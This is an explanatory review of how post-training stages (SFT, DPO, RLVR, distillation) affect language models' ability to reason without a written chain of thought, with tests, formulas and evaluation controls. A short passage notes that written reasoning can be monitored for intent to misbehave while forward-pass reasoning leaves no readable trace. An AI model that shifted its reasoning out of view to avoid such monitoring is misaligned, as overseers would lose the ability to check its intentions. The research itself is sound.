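# How instruction tuning and reasoning training affect out-of-context reasoning in language models

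## Out-of-context reasoning and the stages of post-training

Out-of-context reasoning is the process by which a language model reaches a conclusion from knowledge held in its weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) when neither the premises nor the intermediate steps appear in its prompt or output. The primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) illustrates this by asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. When the user asks for an immediate answer, the model replies "Camilo José Cela". When the model writes out its steps, it states that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year before it gives his name as the answer. Both replies are correct, but only the immediate one is out-of-context reasoning.

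The difference comes from how a language model produces text. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token comes from a forward pass, a single run of computation through the network's layers. Each token then becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the longer reply, the model has already written the year 1989 when it has to name a laureate, so it only has to recall who won that year. When it answers immediately, it has no written year to use, so if it combines the two facts, it does so inside the forward pass. Intermediate text like that in the longer reply is called written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and answering without it is called no-CoT answering.

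A model that immediately gives a correct answer may have memorised it rather than reasoned. Evans acknowledges that researchers often cannot tell which happened, and they look for questions where memorisation seems very unlikely. Some of the reasoning may also happen during training. A model trained on many separate facts can sometimes describe their underlying structure without seeing examples in the prompt or writing out steps.

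Definitions of out-of-context reasoning vary. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave an early one. Under this definition, a model reasons out of context when a training document influences its output on a prompt without the model using a chain of thought, and the connection between document and prompt takes a good understanding of both to see. The paper illustrates this with three ways a model might come to answer a question in German. The prompt might instruct it to. The training data might contain the same prompt with a German reply, which the model repeats. Or the training data might contain only a statement that a certain chatbot answers in German, in a document that shares no keywords with the prompt. Only the third way involves out-of-context reasoning.

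Other uses of the term are wider. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, a paper of 2026, describes it as the ability to recall specific training facts that are absent from the context, and on that reading giving Swift's year of birth would already count. Producing a single stored fact with no written reasoning is better called direct recall, because a model may recall each of two facts and still fail to put them together. Evans's own definition is wide in another direction. It asks only that the reasoning be missing from the context, so a long sum answered at once would qualify even though all its numbers stand in the prompt. The stricter sense requires both the premises and the steps to be absent:

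| | Steps written out | Answer given at once |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied in the prompt | In-context reasoning: the prompt gives Swift's birth year and the 1989 laureate, and the model works from them in writing | Silent reasoning over the prompt, such as a long sum answered at once |
| Facts only in the weights | The mixed case: the model writes down "1989" from memory and then uses it | Out-of-context reasoning: "Camilo José Cela", with nothing before it |

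The mixed case needs its own name because models trained to reason at length produce it very often. Evans classifies the written-out reply to the Swift question as in-context reasoning, which is correct for the steps. But the model took the year and the laureate from its weights, not from the prompt, then wrote them down and reasoned over its own text. An improvement in the mixed case is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do in a forward pass, since the model may simply have become better at writing down the relevant facts. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Berglund and colleagues remark that essentially all reasoning by language models relies to some degree on information outside the prompt, if only on what the words mean. The classification depends on where the model gets the particular facts needed for the answer.

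Whether a model writes out its reasoning matters for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can monitor written reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, and that models have to use it for long serial reasoning, whereas reasoning inside the forward pass leaves no text to read. Models may be doing a growing share of their reasoning without writing it down, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better prediction of ordinary text to better reasoning without a chain of thought.

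Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner, has clearly made models better at reasoning in writing, but it is much less obvious whether it has made them better at reasoning without writing out the steps.

### The reversal, two-hop and declarative tests

Researchers study the silent ability with a few standard designs. In a reversal test, they train a model on a statement of the form "A is B", then give it B and ask for A. For example, they might train it on "Ines Tolland is the composer of *Glass Harbour*", with both names invented so that the model cannot have met them before, and then ask who composed *Glass Harbour*. The inference is very simple, so any difficulty lies in retrieving a stored fact in the reverse of the order in which the model learned it.

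A two-hop test asks a question whose answer requires chaining two separately stored facts. In the Swift question, for example, one fact links Swift to 1989 and the other links 1989 to Cela. The year is the bridge entity, the item that joins the two facts, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers can use real facts, which the model will have learned from unrelated documents, or plant invented ones through further training.

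The declarative generalization test checks whether a model trained on a description of a behaviour, without examples, will carry it out. Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, and trained models on statements about them. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. A model passes the Pangolin item if it replies in German when asked how Pangolin would answer "What's the weather like today?" In a harder version, the prompt names only Latent AI, the fictitious company that makes Pangolin. This version is also a two-hop test, because the model has to link the company to the chatbot and the chatbot to the language. In both versions, the model has to turn declarative knowledge (that Pangolin answers in German) into procedural knowledge (answering in German).

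A model can fail any of these tests because it never stored the fact, because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it from the prompt's wording, or because it can retrieve each fact separately but fails to combine them. Post-training could plausibly affect each of these failures differently, and the likely effects depend on what data each stage uses and what it rewards.

### From pretraining to the instruct model

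*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models' developers, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every stage, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example of the whole sequence.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each token from those before it. Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Post-Training*, write the quantity that training reduces as

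$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $X$ is the prompt, if any. If the model assigns the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is about 0.69; if it assigns 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. The objective rewards predicting the next token in the text, whether or not the text is true. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A second phase, midtraining, added 100 billion tokens that the developers chose to improve mathematics, code and question answering. A third phase used 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents.

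The result is a base model, meaning one that has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Berglund and colleagues point out that fine-tuning makes up a very small proportion of a model's total training data, and they consider it unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires there. A base model can already have been trained on reasoning examples. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written reasoning traces in the midtraining mix to prepare the model for later stages.

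Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on different text. $X$ is now a user's request and $y$ is an answer that the developers supply, which the model learns to imitate token by token. Instruction tuning is SFT on a broad collection of such pairs. It teaches the model to respond to a request, whereas a base model might continue it with more text of the same sort. The answers can come from people or, as in most of the data for Olmo 3, from other models. They can be short and direct or include thousands of words of reasoning, and this choice strongly influences what kind of model results.

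Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Because DPO trains on the contrast between the two answers, it can help even when the better answer is no longer worth imitating. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B made their own reasoning model worse. They then paired answers from Qwen3 32B with weaker ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and DPO on about 200,000 such pairs improved their model's results across their benchmarks.

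An instruct model is post-trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length before it answers. Its training often includes more than SFT and DPO. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, also went through reinforcement learning on roughly 172,000 prompts.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an earlier open post-training recipe, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as a final stage after SFT and preference training. The developers supply problems and a way to check answers, but no worked solutions. The model samples its own attempts, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

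For Olmo 3, the mathematics checker uses symbolic algebra software to compare the final answer with a reference answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The code checker runs the program against test cases. For instructions such as a required format, a set of functions tests whether the response meets every constraint. Ettinger and colleagues also included general chat, where another language model scores the response between 0 and 1, so the reward is only loosely verifiable.

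The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method to a base model without SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for placing its reasoning between designated tags before the answer. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses grew steadily longer. Because the model wrote out its reasoning before giving these answers, the scores don't show whether it also became better at answering without written reasoning.

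The algorithm that turns rewards into changes in the weights is, in this case, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and the checker assigns them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Training then adjusts the weights to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

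The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. The advantage $A_i$ is how far the answer's reward is above or below the group's average, in group standard deviations. Clipping the ratio removes the incentive to change an answer's probability by a large factor in one update. The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

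Suppose the model samples four answers to the Taylor Swift question and one is correct. Real RLVR questions are more often mathematics or code, but the calculation is the same. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. The update makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less so. When the reward comes only at the end, as in the simplest version in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If the correct answer began by stating that Swift was born in 1989, the update strengthens that sentence as much as it strengthens the name Cela.

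If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all four are right. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so inflates the advantages on questions that are nearly always or nearly never answered correctly. In the earlier example, their version gives advantages of +0.75 and −0.25. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that an answer's advantage under GRPO depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt, and that practitioners often draw many samples per prompt for this reason. DeepSeek drew 64 for *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for R1-Zero. Whatever the group's size, at least one answer must be correct for GRPO to have anything to reinforce.

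### Reasoning models and distilled models

A reasoning model is a model post-trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning before it answers. Few reasoning models follow the R1-Zero route. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 with SFT on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other material, and then a second round of reinforcement learning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a shorter sequence, SFT on long chains of thought followed by RLVR, as now common practice.

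Distillation produces similar behaviour by imitation alone. Developers collect a strong model's written reasoning and use it as SFT data for a smaller model. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists the resulting models, including Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. DeepSeek reported that these models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. A distilled model writes long reasoning as R1 does, but has had no reinforcement learning at this stage. Results from distilled models are therefore evidence about the effect of imitating long reasoning, but only weak evidence about the effect of RLVR.

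The order of the stages also differs between families. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several families whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, whereas the Swiss open model Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. A checkpoint taken just after DPO has therefore already had reinforcement learning in Apertus 1.5 but not in OLMo 2.

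The names of finished models also don't always match their training histories. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3 Think was therefore already a distilled model before DPO and RLVR. Olmo 3 Instruct started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, then trained on about 2.2 million examples with the reasoning removed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that the shared stage was used because it improved the instruct model's mathematics and code without making its answers longer. Olmo 3 Instruct is an instruct model by the usual definition, since it answers without a long preamble, but it was trained on millions of examples of long written reasoning. Comparing it with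 Olmo 3 Think cannot show the effect of those examples, because both models trained on them.

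## Four views of what post-training changes

Most researchers who study this question assume that a model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, but they disagree about what post-training adds. One view is that it teaches a model to search its memory in writing. A second is that it makes stored facts easier to produce even when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. A third is that it leaves the reasoning a model does without writing largely unchanged. A fourth is that it teaches a general habit of acting on descriptions. An older, competing claim is that post-training makes a model lose some of its factual knowledge.

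### Searching memory in writing

The main case for written search comes from *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes that a model's weights hold facts that the model fails to give when it answers immediately. For example, code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, a system of medical codes, stands for replacing a urinary catheter, but an instruct model that tried to recall this directly got it wrong. When the researchers prompted instruct models to work down the code hierarchy in writing, from chapter to code range to procedure, the models closed most of their gap with reasoning models. The prompt contained no medical knowledge, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed.

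Writing also has to make retrieval easier. Writing down a related fact can make the right answer more probable, which Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) call factual priming in *Thinking to Recall*. They extracted the facts a model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed statements that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning turned off. With only this short list, the model recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

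The remaining premise is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text led to a correct answer, including a useful search. Imitation may teach a model only to write text that looks like a search. Zhang and colleagues found that distilled models often wrote "wait" and then stuck with their first guess. If all the premises are right, post-training improves the search but doesn't change the stored facts. On the strictest version of the view, the improvement disappears when the model has to answer immediately.

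The two papers support different parts of the argument. Gekhman and colleagues compared the same trained model with reasoning on and off. Their result shows that writing out reasoning helps recall, but not that post-training taught the model to search. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training and found that reinforcement learning on facts a model could not recall improved its recall of unrelated facts, while SFT on the same data barely improved it.

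Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times and still got part of the benefit. This filler contains no facts, so the gain must come from the extra computation. By the strict definition, this is still out-of-context reasoning, although the model has many more forward passes in which to do it.

### Recalling facts without writing

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, argue that reinforcement learning can improve recall even when the model has no room to search. A model gives every possible answer some probability. If the correct one ranks just below a wrong one, the model makes the same error as it would if it had never stored the fact. Repeated sampling helps to tell these cases apart. If each sample has probability $p$ of being correct, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct is

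$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the model answers correctly with probability $p = 0.02$ on each attempt, it has about a 92 per cent chance of producing the answer at least once in 128 attempts. With $p = 0.001$, that chance is only about 12 per cent. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that the fact is missing.

Reinforcement learning can make rare correct answers more common. Yang and colleagues told their models to answer without reasoning and rewarded only correct answers. When a model answered correctly, the update made that answer more likely, since there was no written reasoning to reinforce. The models then improved on questions about facts that were not in the training set, so they cannot simply have learned those answers during training. Before training, they could usually produce the same answers within 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement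 learning made the models more likely to give answers they already knew and added little or no new knowledge.

These experiments used reinforcement learning that targeted direct recall, so the results may not apply to ordinary RLVR, which mostly rewards long reasoning about mathematics and code. They also started from instruct models and asked only for single facts. On SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions, the models hardly improved because they rarely answered correctly before training, which left little to reinforce.

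In pass@k tests, Yang and colleagues found that the trained model's advantage shrank as they allowed more samples, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that the advantage of written reasoning persisted, and often grew, up to 100 samples. Training for silent recall may therefore make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, while written reasoning may let it produce answers it otherwise could not. The two groups used different models and questions, so this is only a plausible reading.

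### Combining facts in a forward pass

The third view is that the ability to answer two-hop questions silently comes mainly from pretraining and from the network's architecture.

One premise is that a model can store facts without being able to chain them. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on invented biographies. The models recalled about 97 per cent of single facts but scored near zero on two-hop questions unless the people concerned had appeared in combined facts during pretraining. Fine-tuning on two-hop questions did not make up for the missing exposure. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that under general-purpose pretraining, silent two-hop reasoning began to emerge only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Much smaller runs were enough for single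 facts.

A second view is that post-training draws on abilities the model already has. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this furthest, arguing that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that the model never acquired in pretraining. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) makes a related argument, and proposes that instruction tuning lets a model find the relevant parts of its training from a request alone, whereas a base model needs worked examples in the prompt. Both arguments are general, and neither establishes how post-training affects two-hop reasoning.

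How RLVR assigns rewards gives the view some further support. A model that writes "1989" before "Camilo José Cela" receives the same reward as one that gives the name immediately. If writing the year makes success more likely, training will favour writing it, and nothing in the reward specifically favours combining the facts silently.

The evidence from frontier models concerns no-CoT ability more broadly. OpenAI's study linked no-CoT reasoning to better text prediction, measured by the base model's perplexity, and found that some architecture changes also helped. Perplexity is $\exp(\mathcal{L}/T)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the pretraining loss summed over $T$ tokens, so better prediction gives a lower value. A model that gave every actual token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. The same study linked reinforcement learning to a different ability, control over what the written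 reasoning contains. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also argues that base-model perplexity strongly predicts the no-CoT ability of the resulting fine-tuned models.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do by how long the same tasks take people. Without written reasoning (no-CoT), GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and the equivalent figure for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. This growth began well before developers trained reasoning models, so reasoning training cannot explain all of it. But successive models also differ in size, data and other ways, and many of the no-CoT tasks supply the facts in the prompt. The case for stored facts in particular therefore depends more on the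 controlled experiments, but Karmim and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### Acting on descriptions

A model can learn a description word for word without learning to do what it describes. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) expresses this difference as two losses. The loss for learning the text is $-\log P_\theta(s \mid c)$, where $s$ is an instruction, such as the code of a function, and $c$ is a context that identifies it, such as the function's name. The loss for carrying out the instruction is $-\log P_\theta(y \mid c, x)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct output. Lowering the first loss makes the model better at reciting the instruction but does not necessarily lower the second.

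Other training data may connect them. Suppose developers train a model on descriptions of fifty chatbots and on sample conversations with each. The model could memorise the fifty pairings. It could also learn more generally to behave under a given name as its training data described. In that case, describing Pangolin as a chatbot that answers in German would be enough to make the model answer in German under that name, without training on any German conversations.

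Cook and colleagues found this kind of generalisation with computer programs and artificial grammars. It occurred when the model was trained to follow some instructions before it saw new ones, and also when it saw all the instructions first and was then trained to follow some of them. The second order resembles the usual way of developing language models, in which pretraining supplies many descriptions and post-training then supplies examples of behaviour.

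Without a chain of thought, the trained models could carry out the instructions they had not practised, though less reliably than when the instructions were in the prompt. This is the most direct claim that post-training can extend out-of-context reasoning. But the researchers designed the training data to produce this effect, and ordinary instruction tuning may not pair descriptions with behaviour closely enough to do the same.

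### How the views fit together

Most of these claims are compatible. Reinforcement learning could improve written search and direct recall at once, while pretraining still determined how well a model combines facts silently. If correct guesses are left out, accuracy on silent two-hop questions is

$$A = K \times C$$

where $K$ is the share of questions for which the model knows both single facts, and $C$ is its composability, the share of those questions that it answers correctly. Suppose post-training raises $K$ from 0.40 to 0.55 and leaves $C$ at 0.20. Accuracy rises from 8 to 11 per cent although the model is no better at combining facts. Yang and colleagues would be right about recall, and the pretraining view would be right about composition.

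Silent composition also matters when a model writes out its reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to take two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deeply in a chain of thought of the same length. Gains in chain-of-thought scores may therefore come partly from pretraining.

The views conflict when one of them is said to describe the only change. If post-training improved only written search, it could not produce the gains in direct recall that Yang and colleagues report. The strong claim in *Continually self-improving AI* is also hard to reconcile with the work on descriptions, unless the models had already learned to turn descriptions into behaviour during pretraining and practice merely brought out that ability. A defender can always offer this explanation after seeing the results, so the strong claim is difficult to test on models with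 undisclosed pretraining data.

### The alignment tax

The phrase "alignment tax" here means a loss of factual recall in exchange for other improvements, such as following users' preferences. Zhang and colleagues, who reject the idea as a general account, cite Askell and colleagues (2021) and Lin and colleagues (2024) among its sources. On this view, recall suffers because post-training changes the weights that hold a model's facts, and its objectives usually don't reward keeping facts that the new examples never use.

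Training might erase a fact, so that no prompt could recover it, or only make the fact harder to reach, so that a better prompt or a written search could bring it back. In one setting, Karmim and colleagues found a serious loss of facts about one group of people after they fine-tuned all the weights of a small model on questions about another group.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in released models, with reasoning models usually recalling more than their instruct counterparts. That comparison doesn't show whether both recall less than the base model. For Qwen2.5-32B, Zhang and colleagues also tested the base model, which scored below all its post-trained versions on medical codes. This is evidence against a large loss of recall from post-training, but a base model may score poorly because it doesn't follow the question format, as the account by Bonial and colleagues would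 suggest.

### What each view predicts

The predictions below compare a model before and after post-training. The researchers tested only some of them, so many are inferences from the researchers' premises.

| Test | Written search | Easier silent recall | Pretraining sets silent composition | Habit of acting on descriptions | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall (no CoT) | Little change | Up | No firm prediction | Little change | Down |
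| Single fact, with CoT | Up | Up slightly | No firm prediction | Little change | Down if training erased the fact |
| Reversal, no CoT | Little change | Up if the right answer already has some probability | Little change | Little change | Down or unchanged |
| Reversal, with CoT | Up if the model can list and check candidates | Up slightly | Up if writing allows a forward search | Little change | Down if training erased the fact |
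| Two-hop, no CoT | Little change | Up slightly, same composability | Same composability | Little change | Down, through poorer recall |
| Two-hop, with CoT | Up | Up | Up | Little change | Down if training erased either fact |
| Declarative, no CoT | Little change | Little change | Little change | Up, unreliably | Down if training erased the description |
| Declarative, with CoT | Up if the model first writes out the description | Up slightly | Up if the model first writes out the description | Up | Down if training erased the description |

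The reversal entries depend on a workaround. A model that cannot directly recall who composed *Glass Harbour* might list composers and recall the works of each, which lets it use the fact in the direction it learned. This works only if the list includes the right composer.

Scores with written reasoning do little to distinguish the first three views, since all three allow those scores to rise. A clear gain in direct recall would be more informative because it would count against the strict written-search view, but it would not show whether the model had become better at combining facts. Researchers need to measure composability to test that, because a raw two-hop score can rise through better recall alone.

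Wrong answers alone can't settle whether post-training erases stored facts or only makes them harder to access. Zhang and colleagues compared the internal activity of base and post-trained models and found that it differed more for questions than for statements of the same facts. They infer that post-training mainly changes how a model processes questions. But the difference was small in the instruct model, and a statement already contains the answer, so similar activity doesn't prove that the model could still produce the fact without being given it. Recovering the answer through a better prompt or repeated sampling is stronger evidence that the fact survived.

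## What a fair comparison between versions of a model requires

A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on medical codes. It answered 22 per cent of the questions correctly when asked for the answer alone, 33 per cent when also asked for an explanation, and 40 per cent when told to work down the code hierarchy. The instruct version scored 38 per cent when asked for the answer alone. Post-training seems to add 16 percentage points on that prompt, but the hierarchy prompt added 18 to the base model's score.

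### Why before-and-after scores mislead

A base model told to "answer immediately" may continue with more questions or explain its steps before it answers. If it never gives a recognisable answer, its no-CoT score is too low, and post-training will seem to have improved recall without written reasoning. If it writes out its steps and the grader accepts the final answer, the score is too high, which may hide a real improvement from post-training.

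Reasoning models tend to reason at length before answering, because their training rewarded answers reached that way. Some of them, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, have no setting that turns reasoning off, and asking for only the answer may not prevent it either. The reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 48 per cent when asked for only the answer, but Zhang and colleagues saw reasoning models work through the hierarchy without being told to, so this may not be a true score without chain of thought.

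Even when both versions comply, they usually differ in their data and in several training stages, so Zhang and colleagues call their comparisons of released models observational. The comparisons show that reasoning models usually recall more, but not that reinforcement learning is the cause. Developers often keep their training recipes secret, so outsiders cannot correct for the differences.

The post-training data may also include the facts being tested. A model that first learned a laureate's name during SFT would score higher on direct recall without getting better at retrieving facts it had learned earlier.

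### Controls and their gaps

The usual remedy for poor compliance is a few-shot prompt, which shows the model several solved questions before its own. If every example immediately gives a short answer, even a base model can pick up the pattern. Every version should get the same examples, but the examples may not be enough to make a model comply. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, but at most 22 per cent of its responses used the numbered steps that the experiment needed.

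Examples in the prompt also cannot give a base model as much experience as an instruct model, which, as *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out, has trained on far more task data than a prompt contains. The researchers considered a direct comparison unfair, so they mainly measured how closely the two models' scores moved together.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models no examples because examples might change how the models reason. The base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text, but with repeated sampling they also produced well-formed, correct answers. Withholding examples is reasonable when researchers allow hundreds of attempts, but it puts the base model at a disadvantage when they allow only one.

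Graders can also score facts and format separately. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asked models for lists of facts, and one of its measures checks for each correct item anywhere in the output, whatever the layout. Scores for facts and layout can rank models differently. On questions that called for a simple list, Ministral 3 3B used the right layout 76 per cent of the time but had a factual score of 5 out of 100, while Qwen 3 Next 80B used it 8 per cent of the time and had a factual score of 24. However, lenient matching can give a model credit for naming many candidates.

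Hybrid models can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them avoids the differences in data and training between separate models. But a model may have been trained more in one mode, which Gekhman and colleagues call the ON/OFF bias. They controlled for it by leaving reasoning on and comparing a single "Let me think." with many repetitions of it. Comparing modes measures what written reasoning adds to one model, but researchers also need the earlier checkpoint to learn what training changed.

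Switching off a model's reasoning mode may also fail to stop it from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to check for reasoning in the answers that Qwen3 models gave with the mode off. On mathematics and science questions, the checking model found reasoning in the visible text of 92 to 100 per cent of answers.

Training can enlarge this leak. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with reasoning off. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 per cent, but its average response also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. When they replaced the small part of the trained model's internal activity that distinguishes reasoning on from reasoning off with the original model's, three quarters of the gain disappeared. These were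 competition problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and a test that accepts only a name or a date leaves much less room for reasoning. Researchers still need to check the length of responses before they conclude that a gain came without written reasoning.

If a model has no setting to turn off reasoning, evaluators can write the start of its reply and mark any response that contains reasoning as wrong. However, a model that can answer correctly but reasons anyway then gets the same score as one that can't. Evaluators may also miss some reasoning because the provider doesn't return all of it. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026), models forced to produce an empty reasoning block did 6.9 per cent worse on average than with their default reasoning. Some of that loss could come from the unfamiliar format.

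Researchers who run the training themselves can remove facts that appear in both the training and test questions. For each test question, Yang and colleagues found the most similar training questions and asked a language model whether any of them concerned the same fact. Removing the matches cut their test set from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, from 3,610 questions to 3,300. They kept questions about the same subject but a different attribute, and questions with the same answer but a different subject, so training could still have made some answers more likely in general. Zhang and colleagues were stricter in their own training experiment and tested only kinds of relation that were absent from the training questions.

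Invented facts also rule out overlap with pretraining. But Balesni, Korbak and Evans warn in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) that a model may fail on them only because fine-tuning is an artificial way to learn facts.

The strongest control is to start with two copies of the same checkpoint, which have the same knowledge, and train them differently. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives a pair of RLVR prompts suited to this. One tells the model to reason before it answers, and the other forbids any preamble, explanation or reasoning.

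Two training runs can still differ in several respects. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B-Instruct recalled about 10 per cent of the test facts after reinforcement learning, against 1 per cent after SFT. Unlike SFT, the reinforcement learning used the model's own answers, sampled new ones throughout training and made wrong ones less likely. To separate these effects, the researchers tried intermediate methods. Fine-tuning only on the model's correct answers, with new samples throughout, reached 9.6 per cent, so most of the gain came from repeated sampling, and making wrong answers less likely added little.

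### The two-by-two comparison

The basic design needs four scores on the same questions, with the same grader throughout and the same examples for both versions:

| | Answers at once | Writes reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | $S_0$ | $W_0$ |
| After training | $S_1$ | $W_1$ |

The silent gain is $S_1 - S_0$. The gain with writing, $W_1 - W_0$, cannot stand in for it, because a model that recalls more facts at once can also use more of them when it writes. The contrast that separates the two is

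$$(W_1 - W_0) - (S_1 - S_0)$$

which measures how much more the model benefits from writing than it did before training. Suppose the score with writing rises from 0.40 to 0.60. If the silent score rises from 0.30 to 0.32, the contrast is 0.18, and most of the improvement depends on writing. If the silent score rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the contrast is zero, and writing is worth no more than it was before.

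From the base to the instruct version of Qwen2.5-32B, the medical-code score rises by 0.158 when the model answers silently and by 0.143 with writing. At face value, training improved silent recall and made writing no more useful. But if the base model's silent score of 0.221 is low partly because the model did not follow the format, some of the silent gain is only better compliance. The difference between the two gains can also shrink because the score with writing is already near its maximum.

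Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, built a related four-way comparison for hybrid models trained with reasoning switched off. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between its two modes, and how far training had moved the model towards its reasoning mode. Reversing that shift removed 42 to 79 per cent of the accuracy gain in nine checkpoints that had improved on competition mathematics. A comparison that relied on the switch alone would have counted that share as a silent gain.

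### Better recall can look like better composition

Two-hop accuracy can rise through better recall alone, and because the model needs both facts, a modest gain on single facts can have a large effect. Take a model whose single-fact accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 while its composability stays at 0.25. Assume that the hops are independent, so that knowing one fact of a pair makes the model no more likely to know the other. The share of pairs in which it knows both facts, $K$, and its two-hop accuracy, $A$, are then

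$$K_0 = 0.60^2 = 0.36, \qquad A_0 = 0.36 \times 0.25 = 0.09$$

$$K_1 = 0.75^2 \approx 0.56, \qquad A_1 \approx 0.56 \times 0.25 = 0.14$$

Two-hop accuracy rises by more than half, although the model is no better at composition.

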